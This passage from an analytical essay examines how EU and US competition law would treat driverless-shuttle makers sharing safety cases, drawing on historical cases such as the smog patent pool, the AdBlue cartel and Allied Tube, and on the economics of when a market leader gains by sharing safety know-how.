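In practice the firms would try to avoid the question by describing the safety gain as a gain for competition. They would argue that passengers who trust driverless shuttles will use them more, that a published template helps newcomers, and that a hospital that can compare two safety cases can choose the safer shuttle. *Professional Engineers* allows these arguments. If the plaintiff had proved serious harm to competition, a firm whose only defence was that the agreement saved lives would probably lose in an American court.

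### Article 101 and its exemption

The EU's main rule on agreements between competitors is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. The second paragraph makes these agreements void, and the third exempts those that bring enough benefits. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain how to apply the article to cooperation between competitors.

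An agreement can violate the first paragraph by its object or by its effect. A restriction by object is so harmful by nature that the authorities need not examine its effects. This resembles the American per se rule, but the authorities must look at an agreement's content, aims and economic setting before classifying it this way. Firms may cast doubt on that classification by pointing to substantial benefits for competition that are specific to the agreement, but good intentions alone are not enough. Other agreements violate the paragraph only if they have, or are likely to have, an appreciable bad effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation.

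The third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions, and the firms must prove all of them:

1. **Efficiency.** The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. **Fair share.** Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. **Indispensability.** The restrictions go no further than the benefit requires.
4. **Remaining competition.** The firms do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

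This lets a firm argue from safety more directly than the rule of reason does, because the firm can present a safer product as technical progress in itself. The European Commission accepts that safety standards can improve products and help customers choose between them. But it weighs the restriction against the advantages to consumers in the market concerned. The consumers of a shuttle service are its passengers, but many of the people a shuttle might kill are pedestrians, so a shuttle maker would be wise to show that passengers gain too.

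Firms that want to bind everyone will probably find indispensability the hardest condition to meet. The engineers' ban on bidding would probably have failed it too, since clients worried about cheap designs could have had an independent engineer check them.

### Protection for those who write standards

Most forms of common safety case would be standards or resemble them, and both systems treat standards fairly generously. According to the European Commission, a standard generally does not restrict competition if all competitors in the market can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the result on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The standards body needs objective voting rules and must keep outsiders informed at each stage. Participants who want their patented technology in the standard should disclose the patents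 in good faith and promise irrevocably, before the standard is adopted, to license them on fair terms. Otherwise a firm could steer the others toward a design covered by its undisclosed patents and charge them once they could no longer change it.

A body that departs from these conditions has not necessarily broken the law, but it must assess for itself whether its agreement complies. For instance, a small group may draft the first version alone to save time, as long as other competitors can join in at the major milestones. The Commission is also not much concerned about voluntary standards that compete with one another, as the rival proposals for automated cars did in 2019.

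The Commission gives an example in which most firms in an industry help write a safety standard. A newcomer has already developed a product that works equally well, and the standards body's own technical committee recognises this, but the specifications exclude the product for no objective reason. The Commission thinks such a standard probably restricts competition and is unlikely to qualify for an exemption. A template that only a monitored shuttle could satisfy would be open to the same complaint if another design could be shown to be as safe. Without such evidence, there might be an objective reason to exclude the other design.

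Making a standard binding is a much bigger step, which the Commission says is "in principle not indispensable". It cites an old decision about Philips video recorders. Manufacturers who adopted the Philips system had to promise to make only recorders and cassettes that conformed to it, which kept out other, perhaps better systems. Their cassettes would have been just as compatible if they had promised only to follow the standard whenever they made machines of the Philips type.

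American law has no equivalent list of conditions, but three statutes reduce the risk. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to judge joint research and development under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993, mainly for ventures with their principal factories in the United States, and to standards bodies in 2004.

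Firms gain more protection if they notify both federal competition agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The government publishes a short notice, and anyone who later sues successfully over the activities the notice covers can recover only the actual loss, with interest and legal costs. If an unlawful venture raised the price of 2,000 shuttles by $5,000 each, the buyers could claim their $10 million loss instead of three times the loss, or $30 million. Notification does not count as approval, so the government can still go to court to stop the venture.

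Joint braking tests or research into better monitors would fit these statutes well, but an agreement on when members may sell their products, or one that stops them doing unrelated research, generally would not. The 2004 act, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, covers a standards body that works openly, balances the interests involved and allows appeals. It does not limit the damages payable by firms that help write the standard and stand to profit from it. IEEE could limit its own exposure by notifying, but a shuttle maker that abused one of its committees would still face triple damages.

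Rivals may also jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their competitors. American courts protect this under a doctrine named after two cases from the 1960s, Noerr and Pennington. In *Professional Engineers*, the government accepted that the order against the Society, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, left it free to lobby. Shuttle makers could therefore jointly ask a regulator to require monitors. They would have less protection if they lobbied a private standards body, as the later *Allied Tube* case showed.

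If the regulator agreed, firms would also be largely protected when doing what the resulting law required, though courts interpret this protection narrowly. The European Commission says Article 101 does not apply where national law requires the anti-competitive conduct or leaves firms no scope to compete. Firms remain liable if a ministry merely encouraged them to cooperate. In the United States, private firms can rely on a state's policy as a defence only if the state has clearly adopted it and actively supervises their conduct. Federal regulation displaces competition law only where Congress expressly says so or the two clearly conflict. The current vehicle rules do not require a common safety case, so they would not excuse an unlawful agreement to adopt one.

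### The missing American guidelines

In April 2000, the two federal agencies published guidelines explaining how they assessed collaborations between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes a "safety zone" in the guidelines, under which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if it and its participants together had no more than 20 per cent of each affected market. The agencies withdrew separate safe harbours for exchanging information in 2023, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, and withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024.

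Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The FTC and DOJ complained that the guidelines took no account of technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and that they risked creating safe harbours with "no basis in antitrust statutes". The agencies advised firms to read the statutes and cases themselves. The withdrawal did not change the law, and Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) notes that the agencies cautioned against reading the withdrawal as a change in how they would examine collaborations.

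Under new leadership, the agencies began an inquiry into replacement guidance on 23 February 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies invited comments until 24 April on which topics and technologies needed guidance, including information and data sharing. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described them as still revising the guidelines. No replacement seems to have appeared by November, when most of the experts in the Chamber's discussion of AI opposed a formal exemption but still saw value in guidance.

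The withdrawal has a limited effect on a common safety case. Most of an industry would have to join for the case to be common, so the participants would usually have far more than 20 per cent of the market and would have been outside the safety zone anyway. They have lost an explanation of how the agencies think, which is useful to a cautious lawyer, but they can still ask about a particular plan. In a business review letter, the Department of Justice states whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct that a firm describes, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Getting either takes time and requires the firms to disclose their plan, so it may be worth doing for a reference architecture but hardly for a glossary.

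### Six agreements among five developers

Suppose five firms make 80% of the driverless shuttles sold in the United States and the European Union. They meet to discuss safety and, over two years, make the following agreements.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A glossary | Low | Each firm designs, prices and sells as before |
| An argument template | Low if it is open and voluntary | Each firm keeps its own design and evidence |
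| A reference architecture | Doubtful | It may exclude designs that are equally safe |
| A ceiling on safety spending | Likely unlawful | The firms stop competing on safety |
| A common release date | Likely unlawful | The firms hold back products that customers want |
| A boycott of non-conforming suppliers | Likely unlawful | The firms use their joint buying power to exclude others |

The glossary by itself poses little legal risk. An American plaintiff would fail at the first step of the rule of reason, because agreeing on the meaning of "near miss" does not make shuttles more expensive, scarcer or worse. EU law probably leads to the same result. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* explains that environmental agreements fall outside Article 101(1) if they do not affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation, and the same reasoning applies to vocabulary.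 The main risk comes from the meetings, because the glossary would not protect engineers who also used them to compare next year's prices.

The argument template has more influence on how the firms work, but it should satisfy the EU's conditions if the five publish it, let other makers help write it and oblige nobody to use it. Completed safety cases are more sensitive because they may reveal costs, unreleased features and launch plans. The five could reduce that risk by giving the cases to an independent assessor, who would report back only hazards and general lessons.

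How the law would judge the reference architecture depends on its details. Suppose it requires a monitor with its own laser scanner, and a sixth maker's radar-based shuttle stops just as reliably. Because the five makers hold most of the market, cities may come to treat their architecture as the only acceptable one. The sixth maker could then argue, in either system, that a performance rule would have been enough, such as a requirement that an independent device stop the shuttle within seven metres from 20 km/h. The five would be in a much stronger position if their architecture allowed any device that met the requirement and they remained free to build something else. If they bound themselves to build nothing else, the agreement would probably restrict competition under EU law, as the promise to Philips did, and they would struggle to show that the obligation was indispensable.

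The ceiling on safety spending can restrict competition even though it leaves prices alone. Suppose each firm promises to spend no more than 5 per cent of its development budget on safety, to avoid an expensive race. A firm that would have spent 8 per cent to win over a nervous hospital now has no reason to, since its rivals have made the same promise. The treaty lists agreements to limit technical development or investment among its examples of prohibited conduct, and the EU would probably treat this one as a restriction by object. An American court might condemn it per se or after a quick look. European and American authorities have pursued carmakers over agreements to hold back on emissions technology, which raise much the same problem.

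Safety engineers will find it harder to give up a common release date. Suppose the five firms agree that nobody will launch a 40 km/h shuttle before March 2028, so that everyone has time to test properly. Their motives may be excellent, and the delay may prevent deaths, but the agreement works by keeping products off the market, even those of a firm that has finished its tests. Defending it on safety grounds would be very close to the defence that failed in *Professional Engineers*. The EU's exemption is slightly more promising because the firms could argue technical progress, but they would have to explain why publishing a demanding test would not have been enough. Any of the five may decide alone to wait until 2028, and all five may ask the regulator to impose the delay. When AI companies sought a broad exemption in 2026 so that they could slow down together, the US administration called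 the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Finally, the five agree to buy nothing from scanner makers whose products do not conform to their architecture. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court reserved the per se rule against joint refusals to deal mainly for groups with market power or control over something that rivals need to compete. Five firms that buy most shuttle scanners could well be such a group, and a scanner maker would have few other customers. The European Commission finds a restriction by object when manufacturers set a standard and pressure others not to market products that fail to comply, and this boycott comes very close to that. Each shuttle maker can still reject a scanner that fails its own tests and tell the supplier why.

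## Cases where shared safety rules restrained competition

American and European authorities have pursued real firms over agreements much like the riskier ones between the invented shuttle makers. Carmakers in the United States and Europe faced charges of agreeing not to clean up exhaust sooner or better than they had to. In three other American cases, makers of gas burners, boiler parts and electrical conduit complained that established competitors had used a safety body's approval against them. A company lawyer could cite any of these as a reason to avoid a common safety case, so it matters what the firms did.

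### The carmakers' pool of smog patents

In July 1955 the American carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the others' patents on devices for reducing air pollution. In January 1969 the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. It alleged that the carmakers had agreed not to compete in developing, making or installing pollution controls, or in buying patents on them from outsiders. The history website Pop History Dig dates the alleged conspiracy from 1953 to 1969.

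Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports the Justice Department's claims that the carmakers finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices, and that they used the cross-licence to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents. W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry had both developed exhaust controls, but the carmakers had rejected them in favour of two systems of their own.

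Sharing patents can spread clean technology, but it can also reduce what an invention is worth to the firm that makes it. Suppose a device costs $10 million to develop and would earn a carmaker $30 million if no other firm could offer it. Suppose also that it would earn each of four carmakers only $4 million if all of them could use it free, because none can charge much extra for something that every car has. A firm that paid for the development alone would lose $6 million, although the four together would gain $6 million. They could solve this by sharing the cost of research as well as the results. If they share only the results, each does best to wait for another to invent something. If they also agree to install devices at the same time, an inventor cannot profit from a head start.

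The people with the most to lose were outside inventors, who faced a single group of buyers, and anyone who breathed the exhaust. No court ruled on whether the carmakers had done what the government alleged. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the government and the carmakers settled the civil suit with a consent decree, a court order on agreed terms with no finding of guilt, and the carmakers paid no fine.

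Several states, counties and cities, including New York and Los Angeles County, objected to the settlement. They wanted a trial because a judgment against the carmakers, unlike a consent decree, could have helped them in their own suits for triple damages. The carmakers would not accept any clause that admitted liability. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in October 1969, but ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could subpoena it.

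The claimants established few of the facts. In 1972, 18 states tried to bring their conspiracy claim directly in the Supreme Court, which sent them to the lower courts in an opinion by Justice William Douglas. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a set of private suits decided in 1973, relied on the 1955 cross-licence and some loosely defined acts of delay. They conceded that their case did not include proof of any specific delay, or of any conspiracy to stop outside manufacturers from making devices. The smog case therefore shows a good deal about what the government considered unlawful, but it is weak evidence that the pool slowed anything down.

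### The size of a diesel car's AdBlue tank

The European case is better established because the carmakers admitted their part in it. It concerns nitrogen oxides, lung irritants that diesel engines produce. A carmaker can remove most of them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where a catalyst helps turn the gases into nitrogen and water. The solution comes from a separate tank that somebody has to refill.

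JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014. They agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and exchanged commercially sensitive information, so each firm knew whether the others would clean their exhaust better than the law required.

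A cartel that fixes both tank size and the distance between refills also limits the average dose of fluid, which cannot exceed the size of the tank divided by that distance. To take invented figures, a car with a 16-litre tank and 16,000 kilometres between refills can use an average of at most one litre per 1,000 kilometres. A competitor with a 24-litre tank could use half as much again and, if the catalyst could make use of the extra fluid, emit less, though it would have to find room for the bigger tank and pay for it. Once rivals have agreed on both tank size and refill distance, none of them needs to worry that another will use a higher dose and advertise a cleaner car.

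According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, then in charge of EU competition policy, said the carmakers had the technology to go beyond the legal standard but had avoided competing on its use. This denied buyers the chance to choose less polluting cars. She did not accuse the firms of failing to meet the standard. The harm to buyers was enough for competition law, although many of the people who breathed the extra fumes had not bought a car. The decision is separate from the scandal over the software Volkswagen used to cheat in emissions tests.

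In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000. Volkswagen's share was €502 million and BMW's was about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to the Commission's press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) reported that Volkswagen had applied for leniency and that BMW settled after arguing its case. DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021) reported that Volkswagen was still considering legal action that July. The company would have found the facts hard to contest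 because it had acknowledged its involvement.

Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) calls the case the first in which the Commission fined firms solely for colluding to restrict technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets. The Commission reduced every carmaker's fine by 20 per cent, according to Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case*.

Since the firms had little precedent to go by, the Commission sent them a guidance letter about the parts of their cooperation that raised no concerns. These included a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, discussion of quality standards for the fluid, and joint development of a software platform for dosing it. A standard filler neck lets any pump fit any car and doesn't affect how clean the exhaust is, whereas an agreed tank size and refill distance limit how much fluid a car can use to clean its exhaust. Engineers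 could easily put both kinds of agreement in one specification without noticing that only the second restrains competition.

### Keeping a rival's product out

In the next three cases, the firms were accused of using a safety rule, or the body behind it, against someone else's products, not of agreeing to hold back their own.

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival burner makers, tested gas appliances and put its seal on those it approved. It twice refused to approve Radiant's burner. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that the utilities would not supply gas for burners without the seal. Such a refusal to supply gas would deter even customers who didn't care about the seal.

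In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated a complaint that the lower courts had dismissed because Radiant had not shown harm to the general public. The Court held that a joint refusal to supply the gas would be unlawful even without proof of such harm. It ruled only on whether Radiant had a valid claim, so the decision does not establish that anyone rigged the tests. The Court later cited the decision for the point that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on the standard itself.

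In the boiler case, a letter was enough to restrain competition, without a boycott. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers. The code is formally advisory, but 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the code required a device that automatically cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, the tube that shows the water level.

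McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel, began to sell one with a short time delay, which stopped bubbles and surges from shutting a boiler down needlessly. The delay was compatible with the code as long as the installer mounted the sensor high enough. If the water can fall at a rate r and the delay is t, the sensor must sit at least rt above the lowest visible part of the glass. For a fall of 2 millimetres a second and a delay of 10 seconds, that is 20 millimetres.

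In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. A lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at a boiler insurance company, over dinner at a hotel. They decided to ask ASME whether a cut-off device with a time delay satisfied the code.

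*Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) describes how James and Hardin got the answer they wanted. Both helped draft the question, and another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME forwarded it to Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee. He could reply without consulting his colleagues as long as the reply was "unofficial", and he wrote that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the fuel would stop before the water became dangerously low. An ASME employee signed the reply and sent it on the society's letterhead.

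McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the letter to customers to suggest that Hydrolevel's device violated the code. Hydrolevel found out several months later and demanded a correction. ASME then explained that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time, but many customers continued to believe the first letter. Hydrolevel sued after James revealed his part in the affair at a Senate hearing, and it was bankrupt before the case came to trial.

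McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000, but ASME continued to contest the case, arguing that it should not be liable for what volunteers had done without its permission. Judge Lumbard of the appeals court recorded that the jury put Hydrolevel's loss at $3.3 million, and that the trial court subtracted the settlements, trebled the remainder and entered judgment for $7.5 million. Hoke gives the eventual judgment as $4.5 million.

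The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, because Hardin had appeared to speak for it and customers had relied on its reputation. The majority reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees did. ASME already had reason to be careful, because the U.S. Department of Justice's monopolisation suit from July 1970, *U.S. v. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers Inc*, was still pending when Hardin wrote his letter. That suit ended in a consent judgment in 1972.

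In the third case, the manufacturers obeyed every rule of the standards body. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through a building, but not plastic. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, proposed adding it. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, the expert panel first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations.

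The proposal still needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and others in the steel business recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. Allied alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits gave a reason for opposing plastic. The proposal lost 394 to 390. If all the recruits voted as instructed, it would have passed 390 to 164 without them.

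Scientific evidence supported Allied's concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. The jury accepted that Allied acted at least partly because it believed plastic was unsafe, and that it broke none of the association's rules. But it found Allied liable under the rule of reason, because Allied had subverted the association's process and could have opposed plastic by less restrictive means. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before trebling, for sales lost because of the code's own influence on the market, but nothing for losses caused by governments adopting the code.

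In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), Allied argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, which the law permits, because governments were sure to copy it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. Justice William Brennan wrote that an agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". Courts tolerate such agreements because expert judgment and fair procedures can make them good for competition, but Allied had undermined that judgment and those procedures. It could have presented its evidence about fumes to the association's members or lobbied the state governments directly.

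Justice Byron White pointed out in his dissent that if a legislature wrote the electrical code itself, steel companies could testify together against plastic whatever their motives. He saw little difference when a private body drafted a text that most states would enact anyway. He also complained that the majority's appeal to "context" gave lower courts no workable rule. Brennan admitted that the case was close, and limited the holding to firms that have a financial interest and take part in the decision, excluding those that only argue for a particular decision. The association allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and in all buildings in 1987.

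### Whether sharing was itself the fault

Supporters of a common safety case can reply that none of these disputes was about the mere existence of a common safety rule. The diesel carmakers limited their own efforts, and the boiler and conduit makers corrupted a procedure. This reply is more persuasive if it distinguishes the level at which each actual or alleged abuse occurred from what firms could properly continue to share.

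| Case | Level of the abuse | What firms could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Smog controls | Patents, confidential plans and installation dates | Research, under conditions |
| Diesel exhaust | The capacity of a component | The filler neck, fluid quality and dosing software |
| *Radiant Burners* | Enforcement of a seal of approval | Objective tests |
| *Hydrolevel* | Interpretation of a written rule | The rule itself |
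| *Allied Tube* | The vote on which products to admit | The code, with safeguards against bias |

The reply is sound for the boiler and electrical codes. Hydrolevel did not object to the low-water rule, which its device could meet, and Indian Head wanted to be included in the electrical code, not to abolish it. Both would have been better off if the standards bodies had honestly followed their own purposes. The remedy is better procedure, and Hoke notes that ASME and other standards organisations have since put more emphasis on consensus in interpreting their standards as well as in writing them.

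The smog case is harder to dismiss this way. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the original consent decree prohibited the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. The government evidently saw the exchange of technology as part of the restraint on competition.

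The information carmakers exchanged helps explain how sharing could restrain competition. An appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists technical reports from the late 1960s. Many deal with measurement, such as how to sample exhaust, how to correct a reading for humidity and how laboratories could check one another's results. Rivals can share this kind of knowledge and still compete to build the cleanest engine. But the list also shows that on 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester presented their planned emission controls for 1970 models, which would not go on sale until the following autumn. A carmaker that learns its rivals are planning nothing better can safely do the minimum, even if nobody has promised anything.

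An agreement among firms to speak only through their trade association has a similar effect on regulators. An official who wants to know whether a stricter limit is feasible depends on at least one firm admitting that it could meet the limit. If every firm keeps to the agreement, the official may never find out.

Chrysler had warned in 1969 that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, and the government later agreed to allow more of it. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let restrictions in the decree lapse, but the court withdrew its approval because the department had not published the required explanation of how the change would affect competition. The version the court entered in 1982 allowed otherwise lawful joint research. It still banned any agreement to delay installing devices or to restrain a carmaker's own decision about when to install them. The carmakers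 could again file a joint statement with a regulator, but could not agree to refrain from filing their own.

The court ordered the carmakers to license the pooled patents free of charge to anyone who asked, rather than simply dissolving the pool. It also ordered their trade association to give the exchanged reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. Any new cross-licence covering future inventions had to go to the Justice Department, as did any agreement to value outsiders' patents jointly. These terms suggest that the government objected to a closed group that shared rights to future inventions and bargained as a single buyer, but this is an inference from a settlement in which the carmakers admitted nothing.

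The supporters' reply therefore needs a qualification, because sharing technology can itself limit effort if it removes the reward for doing better. An argument template hardly does this, since each shuttle maker still gains from a better monitor and better evidence. A promise to share every future improvement to the monitor for free could easily do it. The shuttle makers could avoid the problem by licensing particular monitor designs for a fee, perhaps with a non-exclusive right to use one another's improvements for a limited period. The 1982 judgment let the carmakers make such licences without notifying the government. Each shuttle maker would also have to keep next year's designs to itself, even when the makers' engineers meet to discuss how to test this year's.

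## Why a firm may keep its safety methods to itself

Competition law allows firms to share much of their safety work, so a firm that shares none usually has a commercial reason. One such reason, the second premise of the objection, is that sharing would give away an advantage the firm has earned. How much weight this reason deserves depends on how valuable the advantage is and how much a rival's accident would harm the firm.

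### Safety as a permit to operate

Karl Iagnemma, the president of nuTonomy, urged the industry in 2018 not to compete on safety and predicted that it would not. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, more people said they were afraid of driverless cars, whoever made them. In his post *Nutonomy President says "let's not compete on safety"*, Brad Templeton agreed that the damage had spread to every company but called Iagnemma's prediction "obviously false" for the time being. A company cannot deploy on a road until it can show that its car is safe enough there, so the first to do so has what Templeton called "a temporary monopoly" until rivals reach the same level of safety and find the money to enter the market.

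He thought firms might stop competing on safety once several of them were safe enough across a large region, as Uber and Lyft have with their human drivers. But he expected safety to remain tied to capability for a long time. A safer car may be able to drive faster, in worse weather or on more complicated roads, and each of these abilities opens a market that rivals cannot yet serve.

Waymo had the most to lose by sharing. According to Templeton, it had driven more miles than all its rivals together and had spent heavily on a library of test scenarios, and he doubted it would give all that away to make Uber safer. Bauranov reports in *Issues in Science and Technology* that Waymo accounted for more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides by the summer of 2026. This fits Templeton's argument, but secrecy may not explain the lead, since Waymo had also started years before most of its rivals,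 and General Motors had shut down Cruise.

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews held in 2023 with twelve people from different organisations who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. All of them saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that cars all over the San Francisco Bay Area were collecting the same data again and again. But they worried that a competitor could learn from the data how a firm defines a dangerous event, how it sets up its machine learning, where its cars fail, and who might be liable. They did not think privacy was the real obstacle, because most of their firms already blurred people's faces.

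For example, one interviewee's team had worked out that a person lying on the ground was a good sign of a collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist. A rival that received the team's data could copy the idea. Another interviewee's firm had employed 600 to 700 people to label recordings. A third interviewee made almost the same argument as Templeton, that whoever develops the solutions first is "the first to go to market".

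This is more direct evidence for the second premise than anything on the System Safety mailing list, but the researchers recruited a small, Western sample through personal contacts. The interviewees were also talking about detailed data, not an argument template.

Mohammad Musa and Muhammad Zain Khawaja, in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Open Safety is the Shortcut to Safer ADAS/AD*, propose that firms share test scenarios and pass marks but keep their perception and planning software secret. Musa runs the company Deepen AI and Khawaja works on open-source driving software, so both have a professional interest in openness. They tell carmakers that "your edge isn't a pedestrian-crossing scenario ID". That is true of scenarios anyone could invent, but rare ones are harder to find. Many of the people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed said that finding dangerous situations could take more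 time and money than solving them, so a library of rare scenarios may be a large part of a firm's competitive advantage.

### When sharing pays the leader

A leader may still gain by sharing if a rival's accident would hurt it badly enough. In a simple model, sharing costs the leader an amount r in lost profit, because a rival can enter its market sooner. It also reduces the rival's chance of a grave accident by d. Any such accident costs the leader L, because passengers stop trusting all driverless vehicles or a regulator takes them all off the road. Sharing saves the leader d × L on average, so it shares only if

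d × L > r.

Suppose, for illustration, that r is $10 million and d is 0.06, so that sharing cuts the rival's chance of a grave accident from, say, 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If L, the cost of an accident to the leader, is $100 million, sharing saves the leader $6 million on average, which is less than r, so it refuses. If L is $200 million, sharing saves it $12 million on average, which is more than r, so it shares. The leader's decision changes when L reaches r/d, about $167 million. Harm to the people whom the rival's vehicle might injure enters the calculation only through the trouble it causes the leader.

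The model omits free riding. Suppose four other firms, including the rival, would each lose $100 million from the same accident. Sharing then saves the five firms an expected total of $30 million, but the leader bears the entire $10 million cost and receives only $6 million of the savings. If the other four paid it $1.5 million each, it would come out ahead. However, each would prefer that the other three pay, and their boards would be reluctant to approve payments that add to a competitor's profits.

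Repeated dealings can make firms more willing to share what they know. In *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), the economist Eric von Hippel describes engineers at competing firms who gave one another proprietary know-how when asked. He found such networks very active among American steel minimills, small mills that mostly melt scrap. He analysed the exchanges as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does best by taking and giving nothing, although both would gain from a fair exchange.

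Suppose two shuttle makers swap lessons every year. Giving costs each a net $4 million (the $10 million less the $6 million it saves), and receiving is worth $5 million. A firm that takes without giving gains $5 million once and nothing after that. A firm that gives as well as takes gains $1 million a year for as long as the exchange lasts. If p is the chance that the exchange lasts another year, the firm that gives can expect a total of 1/(1 − p) million dollars, which is at least $5 million only when p is at least 0.8.

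Sharing safety methods works best between firms that can learn from each other. A firm that is far ahead gets little back, though even the leader may have something to learn. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi made an accident worse by trying to pull over. Eight months later, a Waymo car hooked a metal barrier while turning, also tried to pull over, and scraped five parked vehicles with the barrier, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*.

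Suppliers change the calculation because they gain by selling to everyone. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) discusses firms that reveal their improvements to equipment makers, even though rivals can also benefit. A shuttle maker might tell its scanner supplier how to fix a blind spot because it would rather buy a better scanner than build one. And if a supplier is about to sell all the shuttle makers a monitor as good as the leader's, the leader has less to protect. If r falls from $10 million to $5 million, sharing pays even when L is only $100 million.

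Liability usually makes sharing less attractive. A rival can learn from a record of a shuttle nearly hitting someone, but a lawyer can also use that record against the firm if the shuttle later hits someone else. The data can also incriminate the firm's own customers. One interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that many rare events involved illegal behaviour by drivers, who might refuse to be recorded if the firm shared the recordings.

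A more basic problem is that L may be smaller than Iagnemma assumed. A rival's accident frightens passengers, but it may also put the rival out of business and send its passengers to the leader. If the general loss of trust costs the leader $100 million and the rival's former passengers bring in $60 million, L is only $40 million, and sharing saves the leader $2.4 million on average. Waymo's share of the market since Cruise closed suggests that a leader can gain in this way.

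### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had much more to fear from one another's accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants and passes on lessons from failures. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies.

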